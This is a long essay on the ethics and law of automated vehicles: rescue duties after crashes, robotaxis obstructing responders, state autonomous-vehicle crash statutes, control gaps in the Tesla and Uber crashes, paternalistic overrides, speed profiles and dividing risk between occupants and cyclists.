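Pulling over to clear the lane, as John's car did, is usually right after a minor collision, but it is close to the worst thing a car can do when someone is trapped underneath. After a crash, a vehicle needs to stay still until a person or system has established where the victims are, and the instruction "stop and help" is too vague to guarantee that.

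Driverless cars have also got in the way of people trying to help. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed and wounded people outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Footage showed a Waymo robotaxi standing across the road in front of emergency vehicles (Land Line, *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, 2026). According to CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*), the car inched forward without clearing the way until a police officer got in and drove it off. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said his crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and he did not believe the car had affected any patient.

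The blocked ambulance is one of several such cases. In July 2026, NHTSA said it had identified a pattern of interference with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) likewise describes driverless cars physically impeding emergency services. In November, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a video of a Waymo car trying to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Automation still has safety benefits despite these failures. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found such disruptions, but also notes Waymo's data showing far fewer serious-injury crashes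 than human drivers cause. None of the cars in these cases was trying to assist anyone, and if every automated car stopped at every wreck, many more of them would be in the ambulance's way.

A defender of John's car can reply that the duty to rescue lapses once enough people are helping. The man at the pond doesn't have to wade in if a lifeguard has already reached the child. The first car could stop and report the crash, and the rest could drive slowly past. Cars in one company's fleet could coordinate this by messaging each other. Cars from different companies, on a road with many human drivers, would need a shared channel or would have to infer from flashing lights and people in uniform that help had arrived. The incidents in Austin and San Francisco suggest that current systems do not handle such scenes reliably.

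False detections are a further problem, because serious crashes where no help has arrived are rare and scenes that resemble them are common. Suppose that for every real case a car passes 10,000 breakdowns, tow trucks and parked vehicles with their hazard lights on. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others would still produce about 100 false alarms for each real case it caught. That many would be tolerable for the sake of saving a life if each alarm only put a question on a screen. But if the car responded by disabling the steering and pulling over in fog, the false alarms might hurt more people than the true ones save.

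An empty car has reason to stop even though it cannot give first aid. Stopping inconveniences its absent owner very little, and the car can do several useful things that are risky for a person, such as standing with its lights on between the wreck and oncoming traffic.

### Vehicles in the crash and vehicles passing by

American law treats the Cruise taxi's situation very differently from John's, because the taxi was part of the crash and John merely came upon one. As Goodall explains, the common law generally does not require bystanders to help a stranger, even when helping would be easy. The exceptions are people contracted to rescue, such as lifeguards; people with a special relationship to the victim, such as parents; people under a special legal requirement; and whoever is responsible for the danger. Anyone who starts a rescue also has a duty to continue it, because others may have held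 back after seeing that someone was already there. If courts applied that rule to vehicles, a car that stopped beside a victim and then drove off could be in a worse legal position than one that never stopped.

State crash laws require more of drivers whose vehicles are involved. The South Dakota Legislature's *Accidents and Accident Reports* requires such a driver to stop at once, identify himself and give the injured "reasonable assistance", which includes taking them to a doctor if they clearly need one or ask for it. The West Virginia Legislature's *Duty to give information and render aid* requires much the same of a driver who is "physically able" to do it, but allows him to arrange the transport instead. Another West Virginia provision, *Crashes involving death or personal injuries; Erin's Law*, requires him to stay at the scene until he has fulfilled these duties, though he may leave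 to get help for the injured. If he intentionally leaves a fatal crash and had reason to believe that someone was hurt, he can be imprisoned for up to five years. The Utah Legislature's *Accident involving injury, death, or property damage* (2015) gives operators a similar duty to assist.

These rules assume a driver who can physically help victims and make a phone call. Four states have adapted them for automated vehicles, which may be able to do neither: South Dakota (*Accident involving fully autonomous vehicles*, 2024), West Virginia (*Duties following crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles*), Louisiana (*Reporting an accident*, 2019) and Utah (*Duties following crashes involving motor vehicles equipped with an automated driving system*, 2019).

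| State | Vehicles covered | Duty to remain | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Fully autonomous vehicles | As the general crash law requires | Owner, or someone acting for the owner |
| West Virginia | Fully autonomous vehicles | When state law requires it, consistent with the vehicle's capability | Owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly |
| Louisiana | Autonomous commercial vehicles with the system engaged | At the scene of any accident | Operator, or someone acting for the operator, who contacts the police and supplies information |
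| Utah | Vehicles with the automated driving system engaged | When the cited crash law requires it, consistent with the vehicle's ability to reach a safe stopped state | Owner, or someone acting for the owner, who also makes registration and insurance details available |

None of the four provisions mentions aid to the injured. They divide the driver's duties between the vehicle, which must stay at the scene, and a person, who must report the crash. Louisiana's provision refers to the Louisiana Legislature's *Crash reports*, which covers only notice and information. The duty to give aid is in the state's criminal law. According to FindLaw, hit-and-run driving there includes a driver's intentional failure to "render reasonable aid", a description that is hard to apply to a truck with no driver.

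Utah's provision has an odder gap. It requires the vehicle to remain at the scene only when one section of the crash law requires it. Until July 2026 that section was the Utah Legislature's *Accident involving property damage* (2019), which covered accidents "resulting only in damage to another vehicle or other property". Read on its own, the provision therefore didn't require a vehicle to remain after hitting a person. Other sections of the crash law do require an operator to stop and remain after a death, so the gap looks like a drafting error. It would still matter if nobody could identify the operator.

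South Dakota's provision is the strictest. If the vehicle fails to remain, or otherwise fails to operate in compliance with the crash law, the state imputes that failure to the owner, who "may be charged and convicted". A driver who leaves a crash in which someone was hurt commits a felony. Since the crash law also contains the duty of reasonable assistance, a prosecutor might argue that an owner is guilty if her empty car stood beside an injured man and did not call for help. She could answer that giving assistance is not part of "operating" a vehicle, and the text does not settle the point. The rule ensures that someone can be charged, but not that the tracing condition is met, because the owner may not have understood the system or been able to change what it did. A company that runs a fleet can test its software and staff a control room, but a private owner asleep at home cannot.

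Passengers may also have duties. In South Dakota and Utah, if a driver is physically incapable of reporting a crash, an occupant who can report it must do so. The legislatures presumably had an unconscious driver in mind, but a court could also read the laws to cover a software driver.

There are moral reasons to ask more of a vehicle involved in the crash than of one passing by. It may have caused the injury, it is already there, and its cameras may hold the best record of what happened. The occupant's journey is also no reason against helping, because the vehicle ought to stop whether or not anyone needs help. The case for overriding an occupant who wants to leave is therefore strong, but the occupant of a passing car can fairly say that it does not apply to them.

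### General duties to assist

None of the crash laws above would have obliged John to stop, because his car was not involved, but in some places he would still have had a legal duty to help. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who fails to help at an accident when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, in particular when they can give it without considerable danger to themselves and without neglecting other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Since 2017, the section has also punished people who obstruct those giving help. Article 450 of the Dutch Criminal Code is narrower. It applies to people who witness someone in immediate danger of death and fail to give help that they could give without reasonable fear of danger to themselves or others, and it punishes them only if the person in danger dies. The maximum penalty is three months'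 detention.

Louisiana has a general duty too, despite the common-law rule. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Failure to seek assistance* (2018), anyone at the scene of an emergency who *knows* that someone else is seriously hurt must give reasonable assistance, as far as they can without danger. Reporting the need for medical help counts as assistance. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim dies.

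Whether John had the legal obligation that his car enforced therefore depends on where he was. In Germany he probably had a duty to stop if nobody else was helping. In the Netherlands he would have committed this offence only if someone died. In Louisiana a phone call might have been enough, and his car had already made one. In South Dakota none of the provisions discussed here required him to do anything. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to follow rescue law would need different software for each place, and in most of these places the law would not support the car's order to put on a safety vest and get out.

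The word "knows" in the Louisiana statute also means that a passenger who sleeps through the scene has no duty. If the car detects the victim and wakes the passenger, she acquires a duty, along with the risk of prosecution. Customers might therefore prefer a car that leaves them asleep, and a manufacturer might provide one. A legislature could remove the incentive by requiring the operator or manufacturer to have the car report what it detects, whatever the passenger knows.

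### Having a duty and being made to perform it

Even countries that recognise a duty to rescue enforce it afterwards. John Stuart Mill, a firm defender of individual liberty, held that saving a life can be a person's duty, and that he may "rightfully be made responsible to society for not doing" it. That supports fining a driver who fails to help, but it does not clearly support a car that takes the decision away from him. In court, a driver can explain that his sick child was in the back seat, and the court can acquit him. A car that disables the pedals acts before anyone has heard his explanation. Compulsion may also produce poor help, because someone ordered out by a car may just stand about, or may move an injured man who ought to lie still.

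A later fine, however, does not help a victim who is bleeding to death. We also accept being physically stopped on the road when lives depend on it. A police officer can hold up traffic at a crash for an hour, and few of the waiting drivers think she has wronged them. The comparison is partly apt, but the officer keeps people from doing harm or getting in the way. She rarely forces them to help with the rescue, and a driver with his own emergency can explain it to her. A defender of John's car has to justify letting a machine force people to help, with no exception for those who have a good reason to keep going.

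The objection from force is much stronger against private cars than against robotaxis. A coach driver who stops at a wreck delays her passengers, but she is doing her own duty, not forcing them to do theirs. A robotaxi operator that stops its own vehicle is in a similar position, at least if it has told customers that this may happen and makes exceptions for their emergencies. John owned his car, so nobody else's duty was at stake in how he used it, and the designer who removed the pedals was using John's property to make him act. The order to get out is harder to justify in both kinds of vehicle, though no car can enforce it, and John could have stayed in his seat.

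### Less demanding designs

An automatic emergency call would keep the most useful thing John's car did without the compulsion. Since 2018, the European Union has required new car models to carry eCall, which dials the emergency number when the car's own sensors register a serious crash. Extending eCall to crashes that a car passes would not burden the occupant, and it would replace some of the witnesses lost to automation. Dispatchers would have to deal with the false alarms, so someone should check the scene before the car calls. This could be a remote employee with access to the cameras in a robotaxi, or the occupant in a private car, who is much better than any roadside detector at telling a serious accident from a stopped tow truck. If the occupant is asleep or does not answer, the car could send the dispatcher the picture, marked as unconfirmed.

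Shielding the scene helps the victims more but also creates more risk. A car that stops short of a wreck with its lights on can warn the next driver, but that driver may hit it. An empty car is therefore better suited to this than one with a family inside. The car must also leave when emergency responders arrive, or let them move it, as the officer in Austin did. If stopping counts as beginning a rescue, the operator should not send the car to its next customer until someone else has taken over.

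Offering to stop leaves the decision with the occupant. The car slows down and tells her that someone appears to be hurt, then drives on if she declines. The weakness of this approach is that some occupants would decline, as John presumably would have. But research on bystanders suggests that a direct question may change more minds than one would expect. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Before the recording ended, 85 per cent of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening too. A driver in a stream of traffic is like the second group, and a direct question from her car might make her respond more like the first. However, the students only had to step into a corridor, which is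 easier than getting out of a car on a dark road.

If a passing private car makes a confirmed emergency call and offers to stop, it does most of what the argument for John's car justifies, and it avoids the objections about force and hidden emergencies. The exception is a remote road where the ambulance is forty minutes away and the victim is losing blood fast. A phone call will not save him there, and only the passenger is close enough to help. The duty to stop is strongest in this case, but the car can do least on its own, since it can bring John to the victim but cannot make him press on the wound.

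## Owners' goals and momentary commands

Unlike John's car, which interrupted his journey for the sake of strangers, Lucy's car swerved round the wreck for her sake. Overriding a driver for her own benefit needs a different defence from the duty to rescue, one that depends on a claim about what she wants.

A *momentary command* is an instruction to the vehicle about what to do now, given for example by turning the wheel, pressing a pedal or saying "turn right here". A *general goal* is what the person wants from the trip, such as getting home safely before eight. The difference matters when following the command would no longer achieve the goal. If a driver picks a route over a bridge and the river then floods it, a car that followed only her command would drive to the water's edge and stop, while a car that acted on her goal would take another road without being asked.

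Goals are harder to serve than commands because they leave more for the car to decide. "Home safely before eight" combines safety and punctuality, and on an icy night the car may have to sacrifice one of them. The car also needs evidence of what the goal is, such as a destination the driver has entered or a setting she has chosen. The manufacturer can safely assume that she does not want to crash. Guesses from her past behaviour are much less reliable, because her goals may have changed.

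### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a rural highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that the driver took no evasive action and that the car's automatic emergency system neither gave a warning nor braked, though investigators found it was working as designed. Tesla argued in its defence that the driver had a duty to watch the road and had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

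The driver had control in the sense that the car obeyed the pedals and the wheel, and would have slowed if he had braked in time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that this standard of control suits a vintage car, not an automated one. In their view, the driver intended both to leave the driving to Autopilot, as his long inactivity showed, and to arrive safely, but the car responded only to the first intention.

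The car failed to serve the second at two moments. Just before the impact, it did not detect the lorry. Earlier, it had not detected that the driver was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to respond. Better sensors might have solved the problem of detecting the lorry. To avoid the earlier failure, the car only needed to recognise that nobody was supervising it. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which Autopilot was steering. A brief touch was enough to silence a warning. The warnings therefore depended on pressure on the wheel, much as the husky classifier depended on snow, when what mattered was whether he was watching the road.

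Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call the result a *control gap*. The driver had stopped pursuing his goal himself, and the car was not reliably pursuing it for him. This differs from a responsibility gap, because settling who was to blame would not have made the drive any safer. Calvert and colleagues find a similar gap in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber's car detected her six seconds before the collision, and 1.3 seconds before impact its software determined that the car needed to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the car had no function to alert the test driver. Calvert and colleagues also cite evidence that people who only monitor a machine lose awareness of their surroundings and react slowly, so many drivers may be unable to follow an instruction to stay vigilant.

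Detection also remains a problem. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA has escalated its inquiry into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in glare, fog and dust. FSD is more capable than Autopilot but is still a Level 2 system.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude from the 2016 case that more automation can mean more human control. A car that had braked for the lorry, or stopped when its driver was not paying attention, would have done more by itself and more of what the driver wanted. They add that the automation must respond to the relevant human reasons. A taxi that drove itself perfectly but chose whichever route earned its operator the most money would not give the passenger more control.

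The conclusion is easier to accept for the whole system of people and machines than for the person in the vehicle. Calvert and colleagues' illustrative table of who might have meaningful control lists the driver and the system's designer at automation Levels 1 to 3, but only the designer at Levels 4 and 5. More automation can therefore serve a driver's goals better while someone else decides how to achieve them.

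### Why serve owners' goals?

The argument from autonomy is that people run their lives largely through plans. Someone who wants to be rested for work tomorrow needs to coordinate her actions tonight, and a car that helps her do this supports her authority over her own life. But people also exercise autonomy when they change their plans, and the first sign of a new plan is often a command that conflicts with the old one.

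Consent offers another justification. A buyer who knows that her car will sometimes swerve on its own has agreed to it in advance. Her agreement counts for less if she misunderstood what she was buying. Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" because Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The American name is still Full Self-Driving, with "Supervised" in brackets. The buyer's consent also does not extend to a friend who borrows the car, and a software update may change what the buyer agreed to.

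The idea that a car is its owner's instrument and should do what the owner wants supports obeying commands at least as well as serving goals, since people want their tools to act as directed. The idea also cannot justify harming other people. Calvert and colleagues imagine a driver who would ignore a stop sign because he wants to get home quickly, and they hope that an automated car would stop anyway. His wish to get home is a general goal, so a car that served goals without limit would run the stop sign.

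Finally, drivers may trust a car more if it serves their goals, and they may not use a car they distrust. This claim is partly empirical, and two studies from Delft are relevant to it.

### What drivers report

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with Tesla owners who were testing a beta version of FSD. An earlier project had recruited 103 of them through social media and interviewed them over Zoom, and 99 interviews were good enough to use. The researchers searched the transcripts for words about a driving task, such as "brake", that occurred close to words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had "tracked" the driver's reasons in each passage, which meant doing what the driver expected in steering, braking or accelerating. Added up over the four driving tasks in the study, the passages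 divide as follows:

| How the driver felt | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had not done what they expected. In 13 passages, however, drivers felt safe even though the car had not done what they expected. Some said they could easily take over, including one who almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The car apparently served the driver's goal of getting there sooner, but the study counts this as a failure to track the driver's reasons because its measure is based on what drivers expected from each manoeuvre.

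The link between tracking and feeling safe is also weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Both judgements come from the same remark, and someone describing a fright will naturally mention that the car did something unexpected. The participants had also chosen to test unfinished software, so they may have been unusually tolerant of its mistakes.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured what drivers did as well as what they said. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h and helped steer. In every automated drive it also headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. Each person drove four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*,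 the driver and the automation could turn the wheel together, and each sensed the other's force. In *traded control*, the automation stopped steering once the driver applied enough force, and resumed after the driver let go.

Drivers reacted faster in shared control, used less peak force and kept a longer margin before a collision. They also tended to report a stronger sense of control, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory. The data confirmed only one of the researchers' 15 predictions about how behaviour relates to perception: the more the driver and the automation conflicted over steering, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Another relation was significant but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with drivers who reacted more slowly reporting more control. The study had few participants, mostly from one university, so it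 could easily have missed real effects.

The study's most useful result for the argument about trust is that people felt better understood on some drives than on others, even though the automation always followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver. The difference apparently arose because the steering resisted them less on those drives. A manufacturer could therefore make customers feel understood by tuning the steering, without making the car serve their goals any better. So although trust is a reason to build cars that serve people's goals, people's trust in a particular car is poor evidence that it serves theirs.

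### When may a car override its driver?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for her own good. Mill generally opposed it, but allowed an exception that closely fits Lucy's case. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back. Mill argued that this does not infringe the man's liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk, and the man understands it, others may warn him but should normally let him cross.

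Lucy did not know about the wreck, there was no time to explain the swerve to her, and she would almost certainly have swerved herself if she had seen it. The car also returned control of the steering within seconds. If she had seen the wreck and was edging towards it to look for survivors, the same swerve would have overridden an informed choice. Sensors might not distinguish the two situations, so a driver who firmly resists an intervention by the car should usually be able to override it. George and colleagues likewise recommend making it effortless for drivers to intervene.

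The case is different when a driver changes her mind. Suppose she sets her car for home, then steers towards an earlier exit because she has decided to visit her sister. Under the two-rule algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch, a distal plan defeats a proximal intention that conflicts with it, so the car will keep her on the motorway if its software still treats "home" as her plan. A defender of the algorithm can correctly reply that she has dropped the old plan, so nothing conflicts with her steering. But the car has only a stored destination and a movement of the wheel, and it has to determine which is out of date.

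The consequences of a mistake can help to settle this. If the car lets her take the exit by mistake, she loses ten minutes, but if it keeps her on the motorway against her will, it takes her somewhere she no longer wants to go. In Lucy's case, obeying the steering could have been fatal. A car should therefore treat an ordinary change of route as a change of plan, and intervene only when a command would lead to serious harm that the driver evidently does not intend.

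Speech could make new plans easier to recognise, because a spoken command can include the reason for it, which a turn of the wheel can't. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* also reports that in June 2026 Elon Musk said drivers would be able to guide FSD through the chatbot Grok in about three months. He was answering a request from an owner, who had suggested commands such as "Drop us off right here, we'll walk due to traffic".

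Sometimes a driver expects to change her mind and wants to prevent it. Someone who knows that she speeds when she is late might set a speed limit in the morning for the drive home. If she tries to exceed it that evening, both wishes are hers, so a car that keeps to the limit is not imposing someone else's idea of what is good for her. She still needs a way to lift the limit, because she may face an emergency she did not foresee.

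A passenger with chest pains who tells the car to speed to hospital presents a different problem, because her command serves her goal. Refusing in order to protect pedestrians is not paternalistic. Refusing on an empty road would be paternalistic if the manufacturer's only reason was her own safety, and she might be right that the extra risk was worth taking. However, speeding may save little time. Driving ten kilometres at a steady 70 km/h instead of 50 saves less than three and a half minutes.

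The car may be able to serve her goal better by choosing the nearest hospital with an emergency department, alerting the staff, or arranging to meet an ambulance whose crew can begin treatment. If she understands these options and still wants to go faster, the manufacturer can no longer plausibly claim that the car is refusing in order to serve her goal. The car is then enforcing a limit that somebody else chose, and it should tell her that, even if the limit is justified.

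### Selectable driving styles

Earlier versions of FSD let drivers set a maximum speed. Tesla has replaced that setting with five "speed profiles", which run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" and also affect how often the car overtakes and changes lanes. An August 2026 report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, dates the change to the release of version 14 in 2025, while SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates it to July 2026.

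A maximum speed is a precise instruction that a driver can give in advance. The "Mad Max" profile is much vaguer, and IT之家 reports that software updates have changed how the profiles behave, sometimes considerably. Some owners complain that "Standard" is too fast, while others have found their cars driving below the speed limit in "Mad Max". Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, calls the old maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern" and says the company is trying to fit FSD to the driver's preferences.

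He has a point, because the right speed depends on the traffic. Some drivers in the study by Suryana and colleagues felt unsafe because the car did not accelerate with the vehicles around it when joining a motorway. But a profile could control driving style below a maximum speed that the driver sets, and many owners want roughly that arrangement.

Owners have good reason to want a ceiling on the car's speed, because they are responsible for it. In August 2026, police in Parker stopped a Tesla doing 64 miles per hour in a 45 zone. SlashGear reports that the driver blamed FSD and the police replied that he was still legally responsible. He could have taken over, but a driver who chooses a profile without knowing what speed it will produce has less control over the offence than one who sets the speed himself.

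Tesla has also dropped one way of asking drivers what they wanted. Under version 14, a driver who took over had to choose from a menu whether the reason was parking, navigation, something critical or something else. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners found the menu so irritating that they pressed "Critical" every time, and that version 15 removed it in November. Such careless answers are bad evidence of what drivers wanted, but a takeover without an explanation is ambiguous too. The driver may have disliked the car's speed or decided to go somewhere else.

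Regulators have focused on whether the car breaks the law, whichever driving style the driver selects. In June 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration urged European Union members to vote against approving FSD until Tesla disables its ability to speed, according to Teslarati. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests by a Belgian road-safety group in which the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it drove through around Brussels. In the United States, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, covering 2.9 million vehicles, into reports of Teslas running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road under FSD (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*).

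A regulator can forbid "Mad Max" from exceeding the speed limit and still let drivers choose between gentler and faster driving styles below it. The choice between a smooth ride and an earlier arrival is largely theirs, as long as the faster style does not put other people at greater risk.

### Owners, passengers and operators

The cases so far have mostly involved drivers who own their cars. When someone else owns the car, the argument that a car is its owner's instrument can work against the person inside. A mother who lends her son her car may reasonably limit its speed, since it is her property and he can decline the offer. But if he is an adult, she may not have the car drive him home when he has asked to go elsewhere, because owning the car lets her set the terms of its use but gives her no authority over him.

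A robotaxi's owner, operator and passenger can be three different parties. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. According to Teslarati's *Tesla starts removing outright Full Self-Driving purchase option at time of order* (2026), Tesla plans to sell it to consumers for under $30,000 and let them add it to the company's robotaxi network when they are not using it. Suppose an owner sends his Cybercab out while he is at work. He wants it to earn money and be back by six. Tesla, as operator, wants it free for the next customer. The passenger wants to catch a train, but halfway there she asks to stop at a pharmacy.

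The owner can set the hours and area in which the car works, but he should do so before anyone gets in. If he wants it back during a trip, it should finish the trip first, because he has let someone else rely on it. The operator may charge for a detour, or refuse it if another customer is waiting, provided that its terms made this clear, but it must let the passenger out when she asks. If she tells the car to stop, it should do so at the next safe place, even if she will miss her train, because otherwise the operator would be holding her for the sake of a goal she has given up.

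None of this gives the passenger a say over how fast the car drives past a school. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is reviewing a petition about speeding in active school zones and that the affected fleet is about 1,000 vehicles. If the claim is true, a passenger in a hurry might welcome the speed, but approving of it would not make it her decision. The company that writes the software and runs the service is the obvious party to hold responsible.

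A private owner who adds his car to such a network could face charges under South Dakota's crash law if the car left the scene of a crash, even though he chose neither the passenger nor the route.

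## The occupant's safety and the safety of others

A passenger who is late for a train might accept a bigger risk to her own life, but a faster car also endangers pedestrians and cyclists. Almost every manoeuvre near another person divides some risk between that person and the car's occupants. Human drivers divide it by habit, whereas an automated car follows software that somebody wrote long before and that may run in thousands of cars.

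### Giving a cyclist room

An automated car may need to pass a cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Giving the cyclist more room makes the car less likely to hit them, but raises its occupant's risk of colliding with an oncoming lorry. Engineers often measure such a risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The invented figures below give the expected number of deaths (or equally grave injuries) per million encounters.

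| What the car does | Risk to the occupant | Risk to the cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Leaves a moderate gap | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Passes wide | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Waits behind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the car has to pass, a designer who puts the occupant first will have it pass close. One who counts both people equally will choose the moderate gap, and one who puts the cyclist first will have the car pass wide. Waiting is far safer for the cyclist than a close pass and almost as safe for the occupant, but following a cyclist at 20 km/h for half a kilometre takes 54 seconds longer than driving at 50. So the conflict in ordinary driving is often between a minute of one person's time and another person's safety, which is much easier to settle than a conflict between two lives. German traffic rules already settle part of it by requiring a motorist to leave a cyclist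 at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and to wait if there isn't room.

The literature has mostly discussed more dramatic cases, modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between letting five people die and killing one. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that this person makes a single choice and knows what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of choices from incomplete sensor data, and each choice only changes the probabilities of what happens next. She adds that nobody can train a car to resolve a dilemma correctly without first deciding what the correct answer is.

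This is a good reason not to treat trolley cases as a specification for software. But even a car that never meets a dilemma divides risk between people. On the figures above, passing close would kill about 50 cyclists over ten million encounters, and leaving a moderate gap would kill about 20. An unavoidable crash raises the same question of how to divide risk, with higher stakes, and the main positions apply to both cases.

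### Priority for the occupant

One argument for putting the occupant first is that she has entrusted her life to the car and cannot get out. A doctor looks after her own patient even if someone else is sicker, and a carmaker may seem to owe its customers a similar loyalty. Another argument is that people are morally permitted to care more about their own lives than about strangers'. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen imagines a careful driver, Sherry, whose car goes out of control through no fault of hers and heads for a man sunbathing in a park. She can save him only by risking her own life and steering into a ravine. Kauppinen leaves open whether she is morally required to do so.

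Both arguments are weak. Loyalty allows a doctor to spend her time on her own patient, but not to harm another one. Likewise, a contract between a carmaker and a customer cannot take away a cyclist's claim not to be endangered, since the cyclist never signed it. Sherry's permission to save herself, if she has one, depends on the life being her own, and Kauppinen points out that the programmer of an automated car is a third party to both people. The programmer also asks much less of the occupant than morality would require of Sherry, who faces almost certain death. The buyer of a car programmed to steer into the ravine accepts only a minute chance that it will ever have to.

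Companies may still prioritize occupants for commercial reasons. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) casts doubt on whether firms would comply with an ethical restriction that reduced their profits, since they normally respond to consumer preferences. The cyclist is not a customer, so his safety affects a company's income only through laws, court rulings or public anger.

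### Equal weight for everyone

The simplest impartial view is that a car should minimise total expected harm, whoever suffers it. Someone who did not know whether she would be in the car or on the bicycle would have good reason to choose this rule, because it gives her the lowest overall risk.

But adding up harms can produce strange results. Kauppinen describes a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that will wreck a thousand empty parked cars. No number of wrecked cars seems to justify the injury. He therefore restricts the rule to *relevant* harms, meaning those serious enough to be weighed against the worst harm at stake. Under the restricted rule, a driver should still hit one innocent person instead of three if there is no other option.

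A harder objection is that automation could shift risk from a vehicle's occupants to other people. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper commissioned by the Dutch road authority, Santoni de Sio (2016) considers a case in which automation greatly reduces deaths among drivers and passengers but slightly increases them among pedestrians. Fewer people would die overall, but some of the dead would be "new victims", who would have lived without automation. The law sets strict limits on injuring an innocent person to save others from a threat that person has nothing to do with. Santoni de Sio suggests that the same limits may apply to road policymakers, but notes that a public authority, unlike a private citizen, may legitimately disadvantage one group for the public good.

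Governments do this whenever they move a bus route or a flight path, so a loss to pedestrians is not enough to make it wrong. The problem in his example seems to be that pedestrians would face more danger mainly for the benefit of people in cars. This could also defeat its own purpose, because people who feel unsafe walking or cycling may start to drive.

### Creating the risk

Kauppinen objects that both positions so far ignore how the danger came about. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time, so she must either hit them or swerve onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Swerving would minimise harm, but only the students took a gamble, which Kauppinen counts as a reason against hitting the man. In a second case, three marathon runners jump in front of the truck because misleading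 signs have sent them off a course that they rightly believed was closed to traffic. They could not have known that they were creating a danger, so Kauppinen thinks the driver should hit one person instead of three.

The difference between the cases is what Kauppinen calls *liability*. A person is liable to a harm if she has lost her right against it by something she did, so that the harm does not wrong her. She need not deserve it or be blameworthy. He holds that people are liable to harm in an accident if they voluntarily did something that they were in a position to know might force a serious risk on somebody, and if they had a reasonable alternative. His argument about automated cars then runs roughly as follows:

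1. Someone who chooses to use an automated car, when she could reasonably have done something else, is responsible to at least a small degree for the risks that result.
2. She is therefore liable, to a small degree, to bear the harm if it occurs.
3. Someone sunbathing in a park is not liable to any harm from traffic.
4. A third party who can direct a risk to either of them should direct it to the one who is liable, unless other moral considerations outweigh this.
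5. The programmer is such a third party, and should by default make the car direct more of the risk towards its user.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 against blaming individual users for crashes, because a user whose automated car crashes has done nothing that other users have not and is merely unlucky. They proposed that users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, since all of them take part in a risky practice. Kauppinen answers that bad luck excuses a person from blame but not from liability. Someone has to bear the harm, and it seems unfair to impose the consequences of the user's choice on a person who had no part in it. The two proposals are more compatible than they look, because insurance spreads the financial cost of a crash but does not determine who is physically harmed.

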